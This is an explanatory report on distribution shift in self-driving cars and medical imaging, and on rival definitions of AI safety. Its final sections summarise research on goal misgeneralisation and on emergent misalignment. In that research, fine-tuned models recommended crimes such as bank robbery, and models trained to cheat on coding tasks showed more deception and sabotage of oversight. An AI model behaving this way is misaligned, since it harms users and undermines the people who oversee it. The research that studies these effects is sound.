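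Waymo's school-bus recall is an unusually detailed example of how a fault can arise. Waymo's software was designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo detected the first case through monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo decided to file a recall. By its count, the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

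The distribution shift arose inside the car's software, when one part started sending different predictions to another. School buses and streets had not changed, so a monitor that looked only for unfamiliar camera images would probably have missed it.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

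Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

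Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November, and called its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted by KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall but was still developing a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For the time being, it had gone back to narrowing the operational design domain.

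A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer directing traffic until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

Updates to a driving system are also subject to distribution shift. Engineers can test an update on every roadworks incident they have recorded, but the next road crew may set out its cones differently.

### Crash rates against human drivers

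Despite these failures, crash statistics strongly suggest that the cars are less dangerous than human drivers. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), compared Waymo's crashes per mile with human rates built from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. The researchers work for Waymo, so an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), is a useful check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the largest study based on liability insurance claims, which do not depend on whether the police wrote a report. Slashdot's *Waymo Says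 Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's own latest figures, from September 2026.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries; 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) |
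| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

Waymo says that its latest figure amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies about 185 crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 1,026.

All of these results depend on the benchmark. Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so researchers must either correct for unreported crashes or compare only crashes that would have led to a report. The IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Streetsblog (2026) noted that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller reduction. Human crash rates also vary by city. In figures from late 2025, Waymo put the human rate of crashes with serious injuries at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and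 0.10 in Phoenix. If a company drove only in Phoenix but used San Francisco's drivers as its benchmark, its relative crash rate would look about a quarter of what it really was.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage. This method can't estimate crash rates, but the results are consistent with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found in junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes.

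The crash statistics are good evidence about the places and conditions in which the cars already drive, including any rare events that have occurred there, but weaker evidence about a new city or software release. They also leave out the closed-lane incidents and the bus violations in the 2025 recall because none of these led to a collision, so crash rates alone would not have revealed either problem.

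### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A 2018 study of 158,323 chest X-rays by John Zech and colleagues became a standard example of distribution shift in medicine. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed it, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. A network trained on images from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

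A network trained only to identify which hospital system an image came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals use different scanners and image processing, and their technicians place different metal markers beside the patient. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

To test this explanation, the researchers resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at the two sources. The network then did about as well on images from Indiana as on held-out images from those sources. When they instead made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the score rose on held-out images from the two sources but not on images from Indiana. Standard testing on held-out images would therefore have given the higher score to the network that relied more on the shortcut.

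Importance weighting would not reliably correct for distribution shift between hospitals. One hospital might use a type of scanner mainly for very ill patients while another uses it routinely, which would break the covariate-shift assumption that inputs relate to diagnoses in the same way at both.

Later research suggests that losses of accuracy are common but usually smaller than the 0.116 (on a scale from 0 to 1) that Zech's network lost in Indiana. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 algorithms for radiological diagnosis in 2022 and found that 81% performed worse on data from outside sources. About half lost at least 0.05, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10.

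Inputs can also change within one hospital. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) tested whether statistical methods could detect the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays by checking whether a recent batch of images differed from an older one by more than chance would explain. They found that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics, and that the diagnostic model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. A drift alarm therefore gives staff a reason to investigate, but the model may still be working well.

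### Approving updates before release

In the United States, makers of diagnostic software generally need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant change to a product can require a new application. This discourages companies from retraining a model when conditions change. A 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, under what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks.

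Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs, and expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. Its plan could specify how it will collect images from the new scanner, which separate images it will use for testing, and how many collapsed lungs the updated model may miss. The company can release the update without another application only if it passes the test. The plan wouldn't cover a version for a new use, such as finding tumours.

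Monitoring after release is less demanding. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of them. But a missed tumour might not be discovered for a year, and even then people might not connect it with the software. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring, and that September it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

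NHTSA, by contrast, does not approve software releases in advance. Prior approval would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if someone had thought to test how the new predictions affected cars waiting for buses. Requiring approval might also have delayed the fix. A plan agreed beforehand could reduce that delay, but only for changes the company had foreseen.

### What a technical account leaves out

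Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with real cases. Several of those cases involve distributional shift, though it was not one of the three problems they chose.

Under safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and a Tesla that drove into a white truck in 2016. Press reports focused on perception. Uber's software had not identified the pedestrian, who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's had not distinguished the truck from the sky. Federal investigators also found that Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings of their test drivers and that the driver in the crash was looking at a phone. They blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla case, they found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that the car did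 not check the driver's attention effectively.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that people's failure to engage with safety features mattered more than the features' technical performance. That may go too far, since better perception could have prevented both crashes whatever the drivers were doing. But both companies knew that perception would sometimes fail and relied on a person as the fallback. The 2016 paper's discussion of asking a human is mainly about what to ask and whether there is time. It also matters whether anyone is paying attention, as in these crashes, and whether enough people are on duty, as in the San Francisco power cut.

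Raji and Dobbe's medical case is a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM Watson developed with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. MD Anderson spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. In 2018 regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation on the basis of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but so few cases would not have changed Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe partly attribute the project's closure to this, although MD Anderson had ended its work with IBM by 2017, before the drug was approved.

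They file the case under scalable oversight because the developers trained on a substitute for what they cared about. It is also a clear example of distribution shift that violates the covariate-shift assumption, since the right treatment for some patients changed even though the patients stayed the same. A monitor that looked only at patients' data could not have detected this shift.

Raji and Dobbe also argue that designers should not be the only people who decide what counts as safe. Waymo's record partly supports them. The company's monitoring found the school-bus fault first, but school districts documented many of the violations, and California's regulator acted on the danger to road workers before any crash occurred.

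### The two demands of 2016

Driving engineers come closest to meeting the first demand, which is good performance in new conditions. Their cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers across several cities, though partly because the companies choose the conditions they drive in and withdraw from those that are too difficult. Medical imaging has a weaker record, since most of the algorithms in the 2022 review lost some accuracy on outside data.

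Neither field has met the second demand, that a system detect when it is performing badly. Waymo's cars often sent requests for help at dark traffic lights and could detect possible flooding, so the difficulty in those cases was mainly what happened next. But some cars drove into construction zones without detecting them, and others passed school buses because the software had determined that they should. Engineers, schools and regulators discovered these problems, sometimes weeks later. Medical drift detectors can show that the inputs have changed, but checking whether the system's diagnoses have got worse still requires the correct diagnoses, which may arrive months later.

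Much of this work is also operations rather than research in any field. Tightening a weather limit or hiring more remote workers may prevent accidents without teaching anyone how to build a better monitor. The snow team would have a stronger claim to be doing research if it found a method that lets the detector detect its own failures and that other engineers could use on different systems.

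## What each definition of AI safety includes

Even if the snow team's work is research, it may not be AI safety research, because people disagree about what that term covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three conceptions of the field and argue for the broadest.

### Three conceptions

On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any kind, from biased hiring to human extinction, so a project to stop self-driving cars hitting people in snow qualifies. The conception excludes ethical research on AI that doesn't aim to reduce harm, which may include work on how AI could make new forms of political representation possible.

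The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked but apply this narrower one in practice. They cite a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which found that members of the AI safety community were generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". They also cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for its emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", taking "long-tail" to mean roughly "catastrophic". That reading is doubtful because the paper's main example of a long tail is unusual stop signs.

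On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. A project belongs to it to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is and recommending ways to reduce the overall risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on distribution shift as safety engineering because it estimates and improves the reliability of a system's components, and research on goal misgeneralisation because it helps identify hazards. The snow team's work is therefore near the centre of the field, while a philosopher's argument that intelligent agents would tend to seek power is outside it.

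### Which conception is best?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of "AI safety" would be most useful, rather than what the term really means. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's most typical research programmes belong together, and whether adopting it would help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

Their argument on unity starts from how varied the field is. Philosophical work on power-seeking has no obvious connection to technical work on anomaly detection, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophical work, and the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the technical work, which mostly consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. The Catastrophic Conception would also obscure the fact that different harms can have the same cause. A language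 model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, but only the instructions look like a route to catastrophe.

They add that no looser definition could work as well, because it would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and nothing would then unify the field. This is less convincing, because "getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend" also connects anomaly detection with alignment, even though it would include a great deal of commercial reliability work. That definition fits governance research less well, so reducing harm may still be the better choice, but it is not the only idea that could unify the field.

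Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception, to compare how much harm each would prevent. In the first, funders rank projects by the amount of harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The others work the same way, except that the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems and the third considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because each restriction excludes some projects regardless of how much harm they would prevent.

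They also describe how the Catastrophic Conception could distort research. Anyone who experiments on a current model would have to argue that the results will carry over to future systems. Two papers could report similar experiments, and only one would count as AI safety because only its authors had made that argument. Researchers who already accept the conception are the most likely to make it, so the rule would favour them without improving anyone's experiments.

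However, the imagined community does well mainly because its funders choose projects wisely, and a definition can't guarantee that. A funder could accept the Safety Conception and still favour projects with quick, visible results. A narrower field might protect research that has few other backers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority by saying that work on them would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it doesn't. But funders have no agreed way to compare, say, ten deaths a winter with a disputed probability of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more convincingly that the Safety Conception would unite the field than that it would reduce harm.

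### Existential safety

Another option is to keep the broad meaning of "AI safety" and give the narrower field its own name. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued for this in a 2020 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes his complaint that many people had told him "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". He thought they were using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing human extinction, which had been hard to raise with computer scientists a few years earlier.

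The blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* gives a similar history. It traces the term's adoption to around 2015, when people worried about extinction broadened their concern to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes, in order to make it respectable. The author has long belonged to that community but is describing other people's motives. If the account is right, cars were in the definition partly for appearances, which may help explain why some researchers later felt free to drop them.

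In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) defined AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, whether the systems are self-driving cars or superintelligences. Existential safety is the special case of preventing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He kept alignment separate from both because many AI systems could each do what their users want and together do great damage, just as many drivers each get to work on time and together pollute the air.

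The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, defines the narrower field of AI existential safety in its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. The definition covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. Work such as preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles or making AI systems more competent in general does not automatically count, but it can qualify as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" the results to existential risk.

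The definition can include work on distribution shift. It covers verifying machine-learning systems insofar as this helps researchers judge whether a system's behaviour "in a potentially different distribution of situations" could cause an existential catastrophe. The snow team might qualify if it developed a way for a network to detect its own failures, explained why the method should also work on a highly capable agent, and planned to test it on one. Hoping that somebody else would find a use for the method probably wouldn't be enough. A funder who rejected the team's proposal on these grounds could still accept that the team worked on AI safety, because the definition is only of existential safety.

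### Safety science and concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Safety science is mainly concerned with harm to human health, property and the environment. International standards for safety-related electronics and for road vehicles are based on this idea. Fearnley and Habli argue that governments and AI researchers have since stretched this definition.

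Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual broadening of words about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. Its meaning spread "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, and "horizontally" to new settings, such as offices and the internet. According to Fearnley and Habli, "safety" has spread vertically to cover everyday emotional wellbeing, which an addictive social media feed might damage, and horizontally to cover systemic injustice and existential risk.

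By this standard, the snow detector is an ordinary safety project and superintelligence is the newer concern. Critch and the blog post give the opposite history, in which people worried about extinction added cars to their subject. Both accounts could be right, since one is about the word "safety" and the other is about the phrase "AI safety", but together they make it hard to settle the dispute by appealing to the term's original meaning.

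It is also debatable whether existential risk is a new kind of harm. An AI system that killed everyone would harm human health on any definition. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of people's ability to create lives they value, which safety engineers did not traditionally assess. Those losses make some scenarios new in kind, but extinction is new more because of its scale and because there are no past accidents from which to estimate its likelihood.

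Fearnley and Habli think the broadening could improve safety cases, since companies would have to state which harms they had considered and why. But they also discuss the danger that "safety" will come to mean too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the governments' declaration had extended the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well.

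In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) accepts some of the expansion. He applies the engineering definition to the use of AI, but thinks that harm should include discrimination and threats to democratic institutions as well as injury. He also wants AI safety to build on the established methods of safety-critical industries. One of his examples of a hazard, a system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog, is the kind of problem the snow team might raise.

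### The published research

Researchers' papers provide some evidence of how they use the term. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic publications for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After reading and filtering, they kept 383, or about one in seven.

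The review sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as corrupted images and mislabelled data. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a later article about the review, reported that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested specific ways to reduce a risk.

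"Non-stationary distributions", the category closest to distribution shift, was the second smallest. Its size understates the amount of relevant work, because the noise category also includes methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and a benchmark for corrupted images. Falling snow would fit in the noise category at least as well.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that equating it with existential risk misdescribes the field. The first conclusion depends partly on their method. They searched for "robust", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness, and finding those papers doesn't establish that they belong to AI safety. But they removed papers whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI, which makes their evidence more useful than a keyword count. They also acknowledge leaving out forum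 posts and most unreviewed papers, where much research on existential risk appears. Their review is therefore good evidence that many researchers connect robustness with safety, but much weaker evidence of how large a share of all safety research concerns extinction.

The review also excluded papers that covered one narrow application and offered no broader lessons. A paper reporting only that the snow team's detector now missed fewer pedestrians might not have qualified, even though the review argues for a more inclusive field.

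### Five projects

The table applies these definitions to five projects. The snow team wants its detector to miss fewer pedestrians. A hospital team is building a monitor that warns staff when new X-rays stop resembling the training images. A software company is fixing an office agent that, when asked to free up space, deletes files its users still need. A university group is testing a delivery robot for goal misgeneralisation. The robot learned its job in buildings where the parcel desk was always beside the lift, so the group moves the desk to see whether the robot goes to the desk or the lift. The engineers of a restaurant-booking chatbot want it to go offline less often at busy times.

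| Definition | Snow detector | Drift monitor | File-deletion fix | Goal misgeneralisation test | Fewer interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | No |
| Catastrophic Conception | No | No | Only as a study of future agents | Yes, if aimed at future systems | No |
| Engineering Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses safety-engineering methods | Yes | No, though some methods overlap |
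| Existential safety research | Only with a coherent plan | Only with a coherent plan | Only with a coherent plan | Yes, if it helps to assess existential risk | No |
| Critch's "AI safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Traditional safety science | Yes | Yes | Only if the loss is serious | If the robot could injure people or damage property | No |
| Literature review's criteria | Only if it has broader lessons | Only if it has broader lessons | Only if it has broader lessons | Yes, if motivated by safety | No |

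The file-deletion fix is the hardest to classify. Safety science would treat losing a lunch rota, which is a nuisance, very differently from losing patients' records, which could lead to injuries. Someone who studies how more powerful agents could do irreversible damage might also use the bug as a small, convenient example of that problem, and the research might then count as AI safety even on the Catastrophic Conception.

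The chatbot project is reliability engineering in the strictest sense. Its engineers would record failures, calculate the mean time between them and add a backup server. But when the chatbot is down, people telephone the restaurant, so the project isn't aimed at reducing harm in any ordinary sense. It would be if the service relayed requests from robotaxis stuck at dark traffic lights, because an outage could then leave a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. In other systems, fewer interruptions could increase the danger, as they would for the shuttle that stops whenever snow covers its camera. Whether reliability engineering counts as AI safety therefore depends on the project.

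The snow team's "yes" on the Safety Conception depends on the project's aim, which may be hard to identify. The company wants to sell cars, and an engineer on the team may want to save lives or may just enjoy computer vision. We can sensibly identify the aim by looking at how the team measures success. If success means fewer missed pedestrians, the project aims to reduce harm, whatever the company hopes to earn. If it means only less needless braking, so that the cars can complete more trips in winter, the project is closer to the chatbot project, even though the team may be training the same network on the same pictures.

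### Belonging to the field and deserving priority

Many arguments about whether a project "counts" are really about whether it is worth doing. Aidan O'Gara separated the two questions when defending the case made in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), an Alignment Forum post. He argued that work on resisting deliberate attacks should "count" as useful AI safety research because progress on it would bring significant benefits, but he didn't claim that it was the best choice for any particular person who wanted to do good.

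O'Gara thought this kind of work should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produced. But he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade, and he worried that its few favoured topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, would not have enough work for them all. In a field that large, a project could be worthwhile even if a group of a dozen researchers would be right to skip it.

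The distinction applies to the snow team, though his reasons don't transfer directly because he was concerned with attackers who might misuse powerful AI, not with weather. Whether snow detection deserves priority depends on how many people it could save, how many others are already working on it and what else the researcher could do. A lidar specialist and a new graduate who could work on anything might reasonably reach different conclusions about its priority, but whether it belongs to AI safety should not depend on the researcher.

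Critch treated whether work counts as AI safety separately from how much it helps. He included self-driving cars in AI safety but rated research on robustness to unfamiliar inputs only one out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety. Paul Christiano questioned his reasoning, but they disagreed about how much good the research would do, not about the definition. In its 2025 safety plan, DeepMind likewise recognised mistakes as an area of risk before setting them aside.

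Anyone attracted to the Catastrophic Conception can likewise say that snow detection is AI safety research and that they would rather fund something else. This concedes very little, and it avoids telling engineers who prevent deaths that their work has nothing to do with safety. In return, those who want snow detection to count must accept that counting as AI safety research doesn't by itself entitle a project to money from people worried about extinction.

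### What the label affects

Labeling work "AI safety" can influence decisions that should depend on the work's merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts.

The choice of definition affects funding most directly. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, supports a doctoral centre at the University of York with "AI safety" in its name, which trains researchers in the safety assurance of autonomous systems. The snow team's problem would suit the centre well. The university also runs a centre for assuring autonomous systems with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity whose literature review of AI safety (2026) includes autonomous vehicles in its glossary. A funder that used the Future of Life Institute's definition would ask the same team for a plan that connected snow to existential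 risk, and a team that badly needed money might be tempted to invent one.

Labels also affect hiring and publication. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop keeping "ethics" and "safety" teams separate, and that the same conferences cover research on both social and catastrophic harms. They say less about product engineers, who can face a similar problem. If a company recruits its safety staff only from people who have published on catastrophic risk, it may miss someone who has spent ten years studying why detectors fail without warning. And if that person publishes only at vehicle conferences, alignment researchers may never see the results.

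On policy, Kasirzadeh argues that a focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems, and can make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction. She wants governments to borrow from older industries, for instance by creating a confidential database of AI near misses, like aviation's. Engineers who have run such databases would be useful advisers, but they would not necessarily know much about an agent that conceals its aims. A government that asks for "an AI safety expert" without naming the risk could easily get someone with the wrong expertise.

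Companies can exploit a vague label too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, a developer can talk about it at length while resisting effective regulation. The broad meaning allows "safetywashing", discussed by Fearnley and Habli, in which a company presents ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. For example, a carmaker that also builds general-purpose agents could report the full cost of its snow detector as AI safety spending, and readers couldn't tell from the total whether it had spent anything on making the agents safe.

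## Whether a car's failure and a misaligned agent's failure are of the same kind

People can agree that the snow team does AI safety research and still disagree about whether its results would help with much more capable systems. Stephen Casper, who later helped write the Singapore Consensus, argued that they would in a December 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that engineers would need better techniques for robustness, reliability and handling anomalies for self-driving cars to go well. He found it "incredibly hard to imagine" that they could succeed without producing tools others could adapt to higher-stakes problems.

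Whether the two failures are of the same kind depends first on what goes wrong in each. If an agent pursues the wrong goal for the same reasons that a car's detector fails in snow, methods that work on the detector have a fair chance of working on the agent.

### Competence and goals in a platform game

A system can fail under distribution shift without becoming incompetent. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent whose only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program varied the training levels so that the agent could not memorise them, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels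 with the coin in a random place, it still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Counting coins can hide the problem by making it look like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. It probably got most of its coins by bumping into them by chance.

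Langosco and colleagues also investigated what their agent was pursuing instead. The agent consisted of two networks, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times the agent got that far, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So even this small agent did not have a single well-defined goal.

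Their formal definition is based on the agent's behaviour, not on what is inside it. It compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following rules without one. If the reward is low but the goal-directed explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid where they could calculate both, they put the probability of goal-directedness at 99.99% for an agent that went to the wrong square and at about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

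Langosco and colleagues thought goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This understates how bad accidents can be, since one involving a power grid could kill a great many people. The more important difference is that improving a car's detector normally makes it safer, while an agent pursuing the wrong goal may do more harm as it becomes more capable.

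The two kinds of failure are more alike in their causes than in their consequences. During the agent's training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured the intended goal. John Zech's pneumonia network, which relied on signs of the hospital instead of the disease, had a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues noted the resemblance and said that in classifiers it is hard to separate failures of capability from failures of goal. The pneumonia network was competent at something other than what its designers intended. A detector that can't find a person behind falling snow is a clearer case of lost competence.

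The remedies are also alike, since both the car and the agent need some training examples of the missing condition. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralisation became much less common when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Importance weighting fails when no training level has a misplaced coin, just as it failed when the training set contained no snow, because there are no examples to weight. If 2% of levels had misplaced coins, each of those levels could receive a weight of about 50.

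A little variety was not always enough. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. The researchers also knew which correlation to break in each game, and the designers of a more general agent might not know this.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers with a model's help. After training on incorrect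 advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

Researchers who measure misalignment usually try to exclude failures of competence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. This resembles the distinction between the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and one that falls in the lava.

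But CoinRun's reward was correct, whereas here the training data were deliberately wrong. In terms of the 2016 list, the fault begins with the objective, but it spreads surprisingly far when the questions change. Its extent also varies. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers could partly predict the alignment scores from the model's internal activations before the narrow training. A company that tested a model on only a few questions could easily miss the problem.

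Bad labels would make the snow team's detector less accurate, perhaps even at recognising things other than snow, but they would not make it recommend crimes such as bank robbery. The detector only outputs boxes around objects, so it has no general way of dealing with people that bad labels could change.

Even so, some of the remedies would be familiar to an engineer. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's activations, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, that sometimes revealed a problem before their behavioural tests did. Monitors in cars also read a network's activations, though usually to detect unfamiliar inputs. The general technique can be used for misalignment too, but someone still has to discover which pattern to look for.

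### Casper and Christiano on tools

Casper's post was a reply to a recent essay by Paul Christiano on the difference between alignment and its near-term applications. Christiano feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make models extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that annoyed users would then turn against alignment itself. Casper accepted this but objected to the more general idea that preventing existential risks has little to do with current products. Besides the technical lessons from cars, he expected researchers to learn from recommender systems how to tell what people truly want from what they seem to want, and he expected laws on weapons and discrimination to set useful precedents. He also argued that present harms matter for their own sake, and that a field with many critics needed allies.

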